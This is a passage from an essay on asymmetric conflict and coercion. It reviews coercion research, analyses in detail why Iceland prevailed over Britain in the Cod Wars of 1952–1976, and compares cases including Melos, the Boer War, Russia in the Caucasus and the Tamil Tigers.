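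Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) later argued, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, that coercion requires both a credible threat of punishment if the target refuses and a credible assurance of restraint if it complies. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, also disputes the idea that tougher threats are enough. According to the University of Virginia, Sechser's quantitative work has found that carrying out threats brings few benefits to a state's reputation and does it considerable harm. That would make sense if other states took the use of force as evidence that the state might use force against them even if they complied.

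*Contra Schelling*, a theoretical article from 2025, argues that coercion by dominant powers has become less effective because more states can now act independently and their interests overlap in more ways. If this is right, strong states' threats should succeed less often than they once did, a decline that neither Sechser's argument nor Mack's predicts.

### Threats that cost too little

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose distinction between starting a war and sustaining one appeared earlier, argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice that threatening to do so no longer demonstrates resolve. It relies on volunteers instead of conscripts, uses contractors, drones and allies, and funds its wars by borrowing instead of taxing.

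As in Fearon's account of bluffing, the target learns little from a threat that requires no sacrifice, because a government that would give up after a week can make it as easily as one that would fight for years.

In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser finds the evidence in Pfundstein Chamberlain's book thin. Pfundstein Chamberlain reports that American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. But those rates come from only 11 threats in the first period and 8 in the second, and a difference in success rates that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

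Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. She counts a nuclear threat against China in 1953 as a success, but there is no evidence that it reached Chinese officials. She credits American ships with making Syria withdraw from Jordan in 1970, which he attributes to broken-down tanks and Jordanian resistance. The third case, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, produced an agreement almost identical to one that Hanoi had accepted three months earlier. Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent. He concedes that the cases are ambiguous, but the sample is so small that the result depends on how they are classified.

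Sechser also argues that if using force really demanded little of the United States, its opponents would have no reason to doubt that it would keep fighting. Pfundstein Chamberlain answers that they expected it to drop a few bombs and leave. Sechser replies that they were right to expect this, because a long ground war still demanded a great deal and the United States did not want one. During the Libyan crisis of 2011, President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops. On this reading, Muammar Gaddafi resisted because he correctly saw how little the United States was willing to bear, which is close to what Mack's account of interest asymmetry would have predicted.

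Sechser's data partly support Pfundstein Chamberlain's mechanism. In his 210 cases, threats succeeded half the time when accompanied by troop mobilisations or conspicuous manoeuvres, and an eighth of the time otherwise. But mobilising also puts troops where they can attack, and a target might give way for that reason alone.

### The disputes that never reach the data

These studies leave out cases in which a weak state expects to lose and gives in to a private request, because there is no threat to record. Their cases are therefore not a random sample of disputes. Sechser, for example, includes only explicit demands backed by an explicit threat of force.

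This selection effect alone could produce the odd result that stronger states' threats fail more often. Suppose there are 100 disputes in which one state is much stronger, and in 70 of them the weaker state yields at the first request. The stronger state threatens the other 30, and 11 (37%) comply. In another 100 disputes the sides are evenly matched, so only 20 targets yield at the first request, and 48 (60%) of the remaining 80 comply when threatened.

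| | Yield before any threat | Threatened | Comply with the threat | Success rate of threats | Demands met overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side much stronger | 70 | 30 | 11 | 37% | 81% |
| Evenly matched | 20 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 68% |

In the invented example, the much stronger states get their way more often overall, but their threats succeed less often, so counting only threats would make strength look like a handicap. The invented success rates are close to the real ones, both for states that outspent their targets and for states that did not.

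States also choose when to threaten. In Sechser's data, only 16 of the 242 pairs of states involve a minor power threatening a major one. A weak state is unlikely to threaten a strong one unless it has reason to expect success, perhaps because the strong state barely cares about the issue. The few threats that weak states make should therefore succeed fairly often, even if most weak states could never threaten a strong one successfully.

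Haun argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that a strong state that prefers war may first make demands it expects the target to reject, in order to justify the attack. Sechser keeps possibly insincere threats in his data because the target may not have known at the time that they were insincere. This is reasonable, but it means that the strong states intended some of the failures he counts.

Wars are even more selective, because a dispute usually becomes a war only after both early requests and threats have failed to settle it. The weak states that remain are likely to be unusually resolved. This makes resolve look less important than it is, just as height would predict little about success in a basketball league that only signed tall players. Data on insurgencies are selective too. Lyall and Wilson say their list surely misses some nineteenth-century movements, especially those that governments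 destroyed completely. Including them would make the decline in governments' success even steeper.

### Support for interest asymmetry and its rivals

Maoz's result supports the broad idea that resolve can outweigh power, but does not show that weaker states have more resolve. Foreign occupiers' poor results after 1917 fit Mack's claim more closely, although they could reflect the insurgents' nationalism, the occupiers' low stakes, or both. Sechser's reading of the Libyan case also fits interest asymmetry.

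The mechanisation result competes with interest asymmetry as an explanation, because it compares armies without reference to how much their governments cared, and the two divisions in Iraq served the same government. Fear of further demands is a rival to Mack's account of why the strong side gives up, though in both accounts weakness can raise a state's stakes. Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument is a rival only if the United States was more determined than its opponents could see. If they saw its resolve accurately, her cases are examples of interest asymmetry.

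Sullivan's percentages and the raw success rates of threats fit nearly all of these explanations. A state with a small army may have got its way because it cared more than its target did, because it asked for less, or because it made threats only when it was likely to succeed.

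## Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain, 1952–1976

Between 1952 and 1976 Iceland extended its fishing limit from 3 nautical miles to 200 in four steps. Britain resisted every step and ended each dispute by conceding most of what it had been defending. Only one person died in the disputes, far below Arreguín-Toft's threshold for a war of 1,000 battle deaths a year. But the same two states disputed fishing off Iceland four times, so we can check which possible reasons for Iceland's success were present each time.

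Britain was far stronger than Iceland. Iceland had fewer than 250,000 people and no army or navy, so its power would be zero on Arreguín-Toft's measure, which multiplies population by armed forces. In 1958 its coastguard had seven patrol vessels and a flying boat. By February 1960, 53 British warships had taken part in the operations off Iceland.

### Four limits and four settlements

Denmark, which then ruled Iceland, agreed a three-mile fishing limit with Britain in 1901. Iceland became independent in 1944, ended that agreement, and claimed four miles in 1952. The new baseline, which ran across the mouths of bays and fjords, mattered more than the extra mile. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson cites an estimate that the new limit enlarged Iceland's waters from 25,000 to 43,000 square kilometres.

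British trawler owners responded with a landing ban, which kept fresh Icelandic fish out of Britain, Iceland's largest export market. *Did he matter?* (Guðni Jóhannesson, 2003) reports that the British government was not directly involved but hoped the ban would break Iceland's resistance, although officials privately thought it was probably illegal. The ban hurt Iceland at first, but then the Soviet Union agreed in 1953 to trade oil for fish, the United States took more frozen fillets, and Italy and Portugal bought salted cod. The trawler owners wanted Iceland to promise not to extend its fishing limit again, but they lifted the ban in November 1956 without getting that promise.

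On 1 September 1958 Iceland claimed a 12-mile fishing limit. This time Britain sent the Royal Navy, whose frigates protected British trawlers fishing in designated areas and stopped the Icelandic coastguard from arresting them. That November the patrol ship *Þór* fired a live shell off the bow of a British trawler, and the frigate HMS *Russell* threatened to sink the *Þór* if it fired at the trawler itself. Under the settlement of early 1961, Britain accepted the 12-mile limit and got three years of restricted fishing in the outer six miles. Iceland also agreed that if it extended the limit again, either side could take a dispute over the extension to the International Court of Justice.

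A left-wing coalition won the Icelandic election of 1971, declared that this agreement no longer applied, and in September 1972 extended the limit to 50 miles. The coastguard had a new weapon, the net cutter, a pronged hook that a patrol ship towed across the wires of a trawler's net. According to Atlas Obscura's *How Iceland Beat the British in the Four Cod Wars*, one cut released a net worth $5,000 and any fish in it, and the trawler had to go home. On a single day in January 1973, the coastguard cut the nets of 18 trawlers.

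Britain first hired tugs to protect its boats, then sent the navy in May 1973 after the trawler captains threatened to leave. Frigates and patrol ships collided repeatedly. In August an Icelandic engineer, Halldór Hallfreðsson, was electrocuted when seawater flooded the compartment where he was welding collision damage to his ship. His was the only confirmed death in the four disputes. Britain withdrew its warships in early October, just as Iceland's deadline for breaking off diplomatic relations arrived. A two-year agreement then allowed British boats to catch 130,000 tons a year, but excluded the largest boats and let Iceland close some areas. Britain still did not recognise Iceland's 50-mile limit.

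The last dispute began in November 1975, when the agreement expired and Iceland applied a new 200-mile limit to British boats. People often call it the third Cod War, because many writers start counting from 1958, when a British journalist coined the name. Britain deployed 22 frigates over the winter, against an Icelandic force built around four patrol ships. There were 55 ramming incidents. One frigate lost its bow, and another never returned to sea service.

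In February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) states that no other NATO member did this to an ally during the Cold War. The agreement of 1 June let 24 British trawlers (Guðmundsson gives 30) catch up to 30,000 tons of fish in Icelandic waters over six months, after which they had no right to fish there.

### How much Iceland won

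Historians usually call all four disputes Icelandic victories, but that judgment depends on what the settlements are compared with. Steinsson defines the winner as the side whose final offer before Iceland extended its limit was closest to the settlement. By that test, Iceland clearly won the 12-mile dispute. Before the dispute began, Iceland had proposed letting British trawlers keep fishing inside the new limit for three years, and Guðmundsson finds that Britain accepted much the same proposal in 1961.

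The outcome of the 50-mile dispute is harder to judge. In July 1972 Iceland was reportedly ready to allow a British catch of 156,000 tons, so the final figure of 130,000 was better for Iceland than its own earlier position. But by the spring of 1973 Iceland was offering 117,000 tons and Britain was asking for 145,000, and the final figure was within 1,000 tons of the midpoint. Iceland seems to have gained by toughening its demand during a winter of net-cutting rather than in the final bargaining.

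In January 1976 the two prime ministers discussed a two-year agreement with a British catch of 65,000 tons. Ministers from the junior party in Iceland's coalition rejected it. Four months later Britain accepted a six-month agreement for less than half that tonnage, so Iceland got better terms by refusing.

Clarkson (2024), in *The Cod Wars*, argues from government archives that Britain wanted a settlement of each new Icelandic claim, knew that it could not seriously oppose the claims, and did not send frigates to keep its fleet fishing off Iceland forever. If so, Iceland faced less determined opposition than the pictures of colliding ships suggest. The argument fits 1976 better than 1958, when the British delegation at a United Nations conference in Geneva was still defending the three-mile rule and offered six miles only late and reluctantly.

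### Fish and the politics of compromise

The table sets out the main explanations for Iceland's success and whether each condition was present in each dispute.

| Condition | 1952–56 | 1958–61 | 1972–73 | 1975–76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland depends on fish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromise is costly for Iceland's leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iceland threatens to leave NATO | Hints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
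| Americans buy fish that Britain refuses | Yes | No landing ban | No landing ban | No landing ban |
| The United States presses Britain | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| The law of the sea is moving Iceland's way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain limits the force it uses | No navy sent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British ministries disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Iceland had far more to lose than Britain because its economy depended on fish. Steinsson's summary of his research, *When tiny Iceland did beat England* (Good Authority, 2016), links fishing to about a quarter of Iceland's GDP, half to two-thirds of its export earnings and roughly 15 percent of its jobs. Pönsgen's *The Enemy within NATO?* (2017) reports that fish made up 87 to 97 percent of Iceland's exports every year after the Second World War, and less than half a percent of Britain's. The two export estimates for Iceland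 may differ because they cover different years or count exports differently.

Icelanders also worried about the fish stocks. *The Anglo-Icelandic Fisheries Disputes 1948-1976* (Carson, 1979) reports that the average catch on the Icelandic banks fell from 298,000 tons a year in 1930–1934 to 185,000 in 1935–1939, although more boats were fishing with better equipment. The gains from excluding foreigners were also large. According to Pönsgen, British and German vessels had been taking about half of a total catch of roughly a million tons. By 1976 Iceland was taking 86 percent of the total.

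This dependence hardly changed, so it can't explain why the disputes differed or when they happened. Iceland needed fish as much in 1965 as in 1958, but its governments made no new claim between 1961 and 1971 because they considered themselves bound by the 1961 agreement. The 50-mile claim followed a change of government. High stakes better explain why Iceland refused to back down from a claim than when it made one. Iceland also chose its claims with some care, stopping at 50 miles in 1972 because the best grounds lay within that distance and 200 miles would have been much harder to patrol.

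Several Icelandic leaders might have settled for less if domestic politics had allowed it. At a second United Nations conference in 1960, the American and Canadian delegations proposed a 12-mile limit that would let foreign boats with historical rights fish the outer six miles for a fixed number of years. Iceland's foreign minister later said that he could have accepted it if it had improved relations with Britain and NATO. But his government had a slim majority, and Guðmundsson finds that at least two of its members from the Western Fjords, a fishing region, would have voted against any such deal. That September the Icelandic prime minister told his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him completely but could not give way, because the communists would take over the government if he did.

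Iceland's ministers were prepared to compromise, but members of parliament whose voters lived off fishing were not. This is good evidence that Iceland persisted because it had so much at stake. Party competition then made compromise even riskier politically. Good Authority reports that the opposition, the newspapers and the public likened it to treason.

Steinsson (2015), in *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?*, attributes Iceland's victories mainly to this contrast between the two countries' politics. As each dispute escalated and threatened security interests more, leaders on both sides had reason to settle, but British leaders could concede more because they faced less pressure at home to hold out. This is nearly the reverse of Mack's political vulnerability, in which pressure at home pushes the stronger state to give up.

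In 1976 Britain had some of the domestic opposition that Mack describes. The press complained that the operation cost far more than the fishing was worth, the Labour Party's central committee urged its own government to negotiate, and a leak revealed that much of the expensive catch had become cat food. But Britain had nothing like the French quarrel over Algeria.

The constraint on Icelandic leaders helped them only once Britain believed in it, which it was slow to do. Icelandic ministers, diplomats and businessmen contradicted one another in public, and in both 1958 and 1972 the British had reason to think that Iceland was divided and might yield. Guðmundsson concludes that Britain gave way in 1961 only after it realized that the Icelandic government had no majority for a settlement on British terms. In his view, Icelanders disagreed about methods but hardly about extending the limit, so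 for more than two years Britain resisted a country whose resolve it had misread.

### The threat to leave NATO

Iceland was a founding member of NATO, and the United States monitored Soviet submarines in the North Atlantic from its base at Keflavík. Icelandic leaders repeatedly warned that the fishing disputes might end Iceland's membership or close the base. This is issue linkage, in which a state brings something its opponent values for other reasons into a dispute. The link between fish and bases predated the disputes. Carson describes a 1946 pamphlet in which a former party leader proposed giving the United States bases in exchange for duty-free access for Icelandic fish.

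Linkage can give a weak state leverage even if it is fairly unlikely to carry out its threat. Suppose that access to the fishing grounds is worth 10 to Britain and that Britain would lose 100 if Iceland left NATO. Holding out for the fish is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of Iceland leaving by less than 10 percentage points. If Britain would lose only 20, that threshold rises to 50 percentage points. In the bargaining models, such a threat makes disagreement worse for the stronger side, which widens the range of deals it would accept to include some that are better for the weaker side.

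Iceland pressed the threat further in some disputes than in others. In the 4-mile dispute, the prime minister only reminded British representatives that both countries belonged to NATO and that Iceland's trade with the Soviet Union was growing. In 1958, his successor threatened outright to leave the alliance and expel the American forces. Iceland came closest in 1973 to ending its defence agreement with the United States. In 1976, ministers again implied that Iceland would leave NATO, though accounts differ on whether they also threatened to close the American base.

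Most of the ministers who made these threats did not want to carry them out. The minister of justice who repeated the threat in 1960 had signed the NATO treaty for Iceland, and his allies considered him one of its most dependable supporters. The danger was real because such ministers might lose control. In May 1976, 10,000 people gathered in Reykjavík, a city of about 82,000, to protest against the base. Even a British government that was sure Iceland's leaders wanted to stay in NATO could worry that a few more collisions would make staying impossible.

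In February 1976 Harold Wilson, the prime minister, and James Callaghan, the foreign secretary, told the West German chancellor that Iceland was less important to NATO than its allies claimed. The West Germans were alarmed and informed Iceland at once. France and the Netherlands told their ambassadors in London to press the British. Norway, which according to *Sympathy and self-interest* considered Iceland's membership of the alliance necessary for its own defence, tried to mediate. Iceland's threat to leave NATO therefore worked partly by frightening other countries, which then put pressure on Britain.

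NATO had limited power to intervene because it took such decisions unanimously, so Britain could block any it disliked. Pönsgen finds that the alliance's secretaries-general tried to calm both sides in every dispute and only partly succeeded. The clearest success came in 1973, when Joseph Luns persuaded Britain to withdraw its frigates on condition that Iceland's prime minister came to London to negotiate.

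### American help and its limits

American help was most tangible in the 4-mile dispute, when the United States bought fish that Iceland could no longer sell in Britain. Good Authority credits these purchases with making the landing ban ineffective. The Soviet agreement probably mattered just as much, and the Americans bought fish partly because they feared Soviet influence. Iceland had two rival superpowers competing for its goodwill, an advantage few small states have.

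Sources disagree on whether the United States also pressed Britain to give in. Jóhannesson finds that the United States pressed for an end to the landing ban. Good Authority says it applied pressure behind the scenes in all three later disputes. *The 1971–1973 Cod War* (Vasquez and Owsiak, 2025) also says that NATO and the United States pressed Britain to concede in 1973.

Guðmundsson finds much less American support for Iceland. In his account, the Americans did little for Iceland in the 1950s beyond importing its fish, and in the 12-mile dispute they urged both sides to be cautious. In 1973 Donald Rumsfeld, the American representative at NATO, wanted to do more, but President Nixon and his senior advisers refused to become involved and ordered him to stay out of it. The United States did not press Britain to give way until May 1976.

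Some of this disagreement may be about words, since a request for restraint from a country's most powerful ally can feel like pressure. But the strongest version of the American explanation, that the United States would not let Britain use force, is wrong. In April 1958 Andrew Gilchrist, the British ambassador in Reykjavík, did not expect the Americans to let Britain coerce a country where they had such important interests. Less than five months later the Royal Navy was off Iceland, and the Americans did not stop it.

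The superpowers did not give Iceland everything it wanted. According to the American ambassador, Iceland's prime minister asked in 1973 for American jets to bomb the British frigates. In 1976 Iceland tried to lease American gunboats, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, flatly refused. That May the Soviet ambassador advised Iceland to reach an agreement with Britain. An Icelandic diplomat guessed that the Soviet government feared some of its allies might leave the Warsaw Pact if Iceland left NATO.

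### Britain's other retreats

Britain's disputes with other countries are the best evidence of what Iceland's own efforts achieved. Jóhannesson's *Troubled Waters*, a study of the years 1948–1964, reports that Norway, the Soviet Union and Denmark (on behalf of Greenland and the Faroe Islands) also extended their control over the sea. Britain protested and had to admit defeat every time.

These countries had little in common. Norway won its case before the International Court in 1951. The Soviet Union was far stronger than Britain, so a weak state's greater resolve cannot explain its success. It was not in NATO, so it could not threaten to leave, but it could link fishing to other issues in other ways. *The cold war and britain's dispute with the USSR over territorial waters* describes British fears that the Soviet government would use the fishing dispute as leverage. If Britain retreated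 before such different opponents, much of the explanation must lie in something they shared, and the obvious candidate is the decline of the rule Britain was defending.

The three-mile limit had suited Britain as a country with the world's strongest navy and a large distant-water fishing fleet. By 1958 the Soviet bloc favoured 12 miles, some South American states wanted as many as 200, and many newly independent countries saw narrow limits as a colonial device. After the Geneva conference failed to agree on a limit, one British official called the three-mile limit "a dead duck". The 12-mile limit lost international support in the same way in the 1970s.

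Iceland sometimes acted before the law supported it. In July 1974 the International Court ruled for Britain on the 50-mile claim, and Iceland ignored the ruling. Jóhannesson says that in 1975 Iceland was "jumping the gun". Guðmundsson recounts the ramming and the threats, but still gives the coming 200-mile rule as the obvious reason Britain surrendered in 1976. On that view, Iceland's resolve mainly determined how soon it got its zone and how much Britain caught in the meantime.

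Jóhannesson's study ends in 1964, so his comparison covers only the first two of Iceland's disputes. Iceland was also Britain's main opponent in these years, and the one against which Britain sent warships to the disputed waters. An opponent with less to lose might have given up when the frigates arrived. The comparison makes it likely that Britain would eventually have accepted wider fishing limits off Iceland, but it doesn't show that a less determined Iceland would have got them by 1961.

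### What Britain had at stake

Britain also cared about the outcome. Jóhannesson attributes British resistance to pressure from the trawling industry, prestige, the principle of narrow territorial waters, the danger of setting a precedent, and the temptation to use superior power simply because Britain had it. The precedent may have mattered more than the Icelandic cod. Narrow limits let the Royal Navy sail close to other countries' coasts, and one official wrote in 1952 that Britain had to "prevent the infection spreading to the Faroes and Greenland".

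In these disputes the stronger state feared further demands, as weak states do in Sechser's account, and its fear was justified. After Britain accepted a 4-mile limit, Iceland claimed 12 miles, then 50, then 200. The trawler owners asked for a guarantee in 1956 but did not get one. The British government got its promise about the International Court in 1961, but Iceland's next left-wing government did not consider itself bound by it. Because Iceland could not reliably bind its future governments, Britain had reason to resist even a small extension.

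By 1975 Britain had little reason left to oppose the precedent of wider coastal limits. It had already claimed oil and gas under the sea far from its coast, and it expected to claim its own 200-mile fishing zone, which Parliament created in the Fishery Limits Act 1976. Britain was therefore using frigates to resist a rule it supported elsewhere. It mainly wanted time for a fishing industry already suffering from overfishing, rising costs and low prices.

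Iceland's stake stayed high while Britain's fell, and the most one-sided settlement came in 1976, when Britain's stake was lowest. This fits the bargaining models, but four disputes are weak evidence, particularly because American pressure was also greatest that year.

### Why the navy could not win

The Royal Navy could stop the coastguard from arresting trawlers only if they stayed in closely guarded areas, where they caught too little to make the fishing worthwhile. It also had to pay for fuel and repairs, and to divert ships from watching the Soviet fleet. Steinsson judges that neither the British government nor the fishing industry could have kept this up for long. Britain wanted ordinary commercial fishing across a wide sea, which required Iceland to stop interfering. In Sullivan's argument, this kind of aim depends on the opponent's compliance.

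Britain could have used much more force. Iceland's coastguard had only a handful of ships, and the Royal Navy could have sunk them very quickly if it had been willing to. Gilchrist suggested milder measures, such as shooting the rudder off a patrol ship and towing it to England for a piracy trial, or seizing Iceland's best-known passenger liner. The British government never took such ideas seriously. Jóhannesson thinks carrying them out would have united Icelanders in fury and brought condemnation from both Britain's friends and its enemies.

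*The Second Anglo-Icelandic Cod War (1972–73)* (Thompson 2022) treats the 50-mile dispute as competition for limited objectives rather than warfare, and Vasquez and Owsiak add that the issue was not important enough for a war. Both sides still used some force. In May 1973 an Icelandic patrol ship hit a British trawler with four shells, and in May 1976 a British frigate rammed an Icelandic patrol ship and nearly capsized it. Iceland's resolve could not have protected its patrol ships if Britain had been willing to destroy them, but Iceland was confident that Britain would not, so it could keep cutting nets day after day.

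Divisions within the British government are a weaker explanation for why Britain gave way. The fisheries ministry generally wanted tough action, while the Foreign Office worried more about security and Britain's standing. Jóhannesson finds that these divisions slowed decisions and prevented the officials who best understood Britain's weakness from prevailing, so they probably made the disputes longer. But in May 1958 the Foreign Office recommended sending the navy, although one of its specialists on the region had argued against it.

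### Steinsson's four theories and Habeeb's idea of power

Steinsson's 2015 thesis tests four theories of international relations on the disputes. Liberal theory predicts that democracy, trade and shared institutions will keep states at peace, and structural realism predicts that states will put their security first. Neither prediction held. Britain and Iceland were democracies, trading partners and allies, yet they endangered an alliance they both needed in a dispute over fish. *Do liberal ties pacify?* argues that such ties even made the disputes more contentious.

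The rationalist approach, which includes Fearon's work, explained the disputes better. Each side misjudged the pressure on the other's leaders and expected its own allies to support it, and the Icelanders thought a friend was unlikely to send warships. Neoclassical realism, according to which domestic pressure distorts a state's pursuit of security, fitted all the disputes.

That last result deserves limited weight. Nearly every government feels some domestic pressure, so the theory is easier to satisfy than one which says that democratic allies will not ram each other's ships. Steinsson's explanation for Iceland's victories is that British leaders were freer to concede. This is plausible, but Steinsson proposed it after testing the theories on these same disputes, so it still needs testing on other cases.

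Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* gives a more general account of how weak states bargain with strong ones. He argues that the result of a particular negotiation depends partly on how committed each side is, how much each can control the outcome alone, and how good its alternatives are if talks fail. A state that is weak overall can therefore be strong on one issue, and he considers it misleading to think of power mainly as military capability.

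Iceland had all three advantages. It was more committed because it lived off fish. It could control part of the outcome by itself, since a patrol ship with a net cutter could end a trawler's voyage without capturing it. And it had alternatives to the British market once the Soviet Union and the United States were buying its fish. Only the first advantage came from caring more. If a storm had wrecked the patrol ships, or if nobody else had wanted the fish, Iceland would have been just as committed but in a much worse position.

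Explaining Iceland's success by its resolve can easily become circular, with the resolve inferred from the outcome, but some observers recognised Iceland's strength on this issue before the outcome was known. A British diplomat in Reykjavík, who had no sympathy for the Icelandic cause, warned in 1953 that the balance of power in the dispute would ultimately favour Iceland. In the spring and summer of 1958 Gilchrist, the British ambassador, proposed compromises close to the one that Britain accepted three years later. Their superiors disregarded both diplomats.

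### Persisting and winning

There is good evidence that Iceland persisted because it had more at stake than Britain. Governments of different parties pursued wider fishing limits, public opinion pushed them on, and the known obstacle to compromise in 1960 was a group of politicians from fishing districts. Pride in Iceland's recent independence and competition among its parties to look tough also played a part, but it is hard to imagine Icelanders feeling so strongly about a resource they could easily have done without.

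The claim that Iceland would have won through persistence alone is much weaker. In the 4-mile dispute it needed other buyers, or the landing ban might have forced it to settle. In the later disputes it needed Britain to be unwilling to sink its ships. It benefited throughout from a change in the law that it did not control, though its example may have sped up that change. The fear of losing Keflavík probably brought Iceland better terms sooner, particularly in 1973 and 1976, but Britain's retreats elsewhere suggest that this fear was not essential to the general result.

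The four disputes do not show how much each condition contributed, because Iceland never lost. Several conditions were present every time, so comparing the victories does not show which ones Iceland needed. The disputes were also not independent. By 1972 both sides had been through two of them and knew roughly how they ended, which may have encouraged Iceland to hold out again.

People in Hull, Grimsby and the other British trawling ports also had a lot at stake. A deckhand in Grimsby could lose his job if fishing off Iceland ended, just as one in the Western Fjords could if the cod failed. The ports lobbied hard and had a powerful ally in the fisheries ministry, but in 1961 British ministers told them that NATO's defences in the North Atlantic mattered more than their interests. After 1976, thousands of people in the ports lost their work. Fishermen on both sides cared intensely, but only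 Iceland's made up a large enough share of their country to stop their government from giving way.

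## Other cases: when higher stakes were enough and when they were not

Many weaker sides have lost even when fighting for survival or independence, though Cassidy (2003), in *Russia in Afghanistan and Chechnya*, writes that weaker forces often prevail over better-armed ones "because they must". If higher stakes are what makes weaker sides win, these sides should have been harder to beat than Iceland, which never risked conquest over its fishing limits. The most useful cases are weaker sides that faced the same enemy twice, or two different enemies, because their stakes stayed much the same while something else changed.

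### Melos, 426 and 416 BC

Melos was a small Aegean island that stayed outside the Athenian empire when most of its neighbours paid tribute. According to the historian Thucydides, Athens sent 60 ships and 2,000 heavy infantry against it in 426 BC. The Athenians devastated the countryside, but the Melians refused to submit, and the fleet sailed away.

Ten years later Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers. Athenian envoys told the Melians they could keep their city and land if they joined the alliance and paid tribute. The Melians asked to stay neutral and hoped that Sparta, whose colonists had founded their city, would rescue them. The Athenians then walled the city in. The Melians twice captured parts of the siege lines, but Sparta never came and Athens sent reinforcements. Someone inside betrayed the city, and it surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed the men they captured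 and enslaved the women and children.

The difference the second time was that the Athenians stayed, and the Melians could not do them enough harm to make them leave. Nothing suggests that the Melians cared less about their freedom than before. Athens also thought it had a good deal at stake. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys say that their subjects would see a free Melos as a sign of weakness. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how he understood the war than of what the envoys said.

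The Melians' high stakes were also a reason to accept the offer. Suppose they valued independence at 100, and defeat after a siege would also take lives and families they valued at 900. They would lose 100 if they submitted and 1,000 if they fought and were defeated. Even if the siege itself did them no harm, resistance made sense only if they had at least a 90 percent chance of success.

### The South African War, 1899–1902

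The Boers, the Dutch-descended settlers of the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, could inflict losses on the British. They went to war in 1899 to keep their republics independent of Britain. By June 1900 the British had taken both capitals, but the Boers fought on as guerrillas for almost two more years.

Arreguín-Toft recounts that after the fall of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were almost evenly divided over whether to surrender. Faith in British civility persuaded enough of them to keep fighting. Their plan depended on the British leaving the guerrillas' farms and families alone.

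Higher stakes were not enough for the Boers against Britain. The British army burned about 30,000 farmhouses and moved the families into camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, mostly of disease. Many thousands of black Africans died in separate camps. The army also built about 8,000 blockhouses, joined them with barbed wire, and swept the country between them. This left the guerrillas with less food, less shelter and less room to move.

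As Mack's theory would predict, there was plenty of opposition in Britain. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicised conditions in the camps, and the Liberal leader, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, condemned Britain's "methods of barbarism". The protests led the government to send a commission, and fewer people died in the camps afterwards. But the government had won an election in October 1900, and its leaders believed that the empire's future depended on South Africa, so it continued the war.

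In May 1902 the Boer delegates voted 54 to 6 to accept British terms. Hunger and the condition of their families strongly influenced their decision, and more than 5,000 Boers were by then serving on the British side. The republics lost their independence, but Britain promised eventual self-government, paid £3 million towards rebuilding, and put off the question of votes for black Africans until after self-government. In March 1901 Britain had offered £1 million and broadly similar terms, so the last fourteen months of fighting gained the Boers rather little, considering what they suffered.

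### The Caucasus in the 1850s and the 1990s

The Murids, a Muslim movement in Dagestan and Chechnya, held out far longer, fighting Russia from 1830 to 1859, mostly under Imam Shamil. They stood to lose their independence and a state governed by Islamic law. In 1845 a Russian army marched through the forest to Shamil's headquarters at Dargo and lost nearly 4,000 men killed, wounded or missing.

After Dargo the Russians relied less on such marches. They felled the forests that hid Shamil's fighters, built roads and forts, and destroyed or moved villages. The end of the Crimean War in 1856 freed more troops, and Shamil surrendered in 1859. Russia had a strong reason to persist, since the mountains lay between it and Georgia, which it had annexed in 1801. Its government also censored the press and held no elections, so it could accept losses for decades.

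Force only partly explains Russia's victory. Arreguín-Toft lists the Murid War among the eight conflicts whose outcome conciliation affected. Prince Bariatinskii, the last Russian commander, paid local leaders and was lenient with villages that submitted. Even Shamil received a house and a pension. A movement may be fighting for its existence while many of its members could live tolerably under the enemy. By making surrender safe for those members, the stronger side can reduce what they have at stake without conceding any of the movement's aims.

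Russia invaded Chechnya again in December 1994 to install a friendly government. By Cassidy's account, it lost close to 6,000 soldiers and pulled out almost two years later without achieving its aims. The Chechens can hardly have had more at stake than their ancestors had under Shamil, but Russia now had competitive elections, including a presidential one in 1996, and journalists who reported what was happening. Russia fought with little restraint, and its bombardment wrecked much of Grozny, the Chechen capital. But the government would not accept heavy losses for as long as the tsars had.

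Cassidy blames the Russian army's habit of preparing for large conventional wars, which left it badly suited to this one. That may explain why the war went badly, though an army with the same habits could have stayed longer. Russia returned in 1999 and eventually won, with the help of Chechen leaders who had changed sides. As in the 1850s, it combined great violence with rewards for those who gave up.

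### The Tamil Tigers against India and Sri Lanka

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, usually called the Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. India sent troops in 1987 to enforce a peace agreement and was soon at war with them. It lost nearly 1,200 soldiers and left in March 1990, while the Tigers were still armed and active. Sri Lanka, which had about a fiftieth of India's population, destroyed the Tigers in 2009.

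India did worse than Sri Lanka despite having more material power. The obvious difference is that the Indians were peacekeepers on someone else's island and could go home, while the Sri Lankan government was fighting for its own territory. This is some of the best evidence that the stronger side's stake matters.

The comparison is imperfect because Sri Lanka's president wanted the Indian troops out and secretly armed the Tigers against them. India also had a new government by the time its troops left. The Tigers had changed by 2009 as well. In 2004 their eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters and later sided with the government. The Tigers had also begun to run something like a state, with courts, police and a front line to defend, which gave the Sri Lankan army a fixed target.

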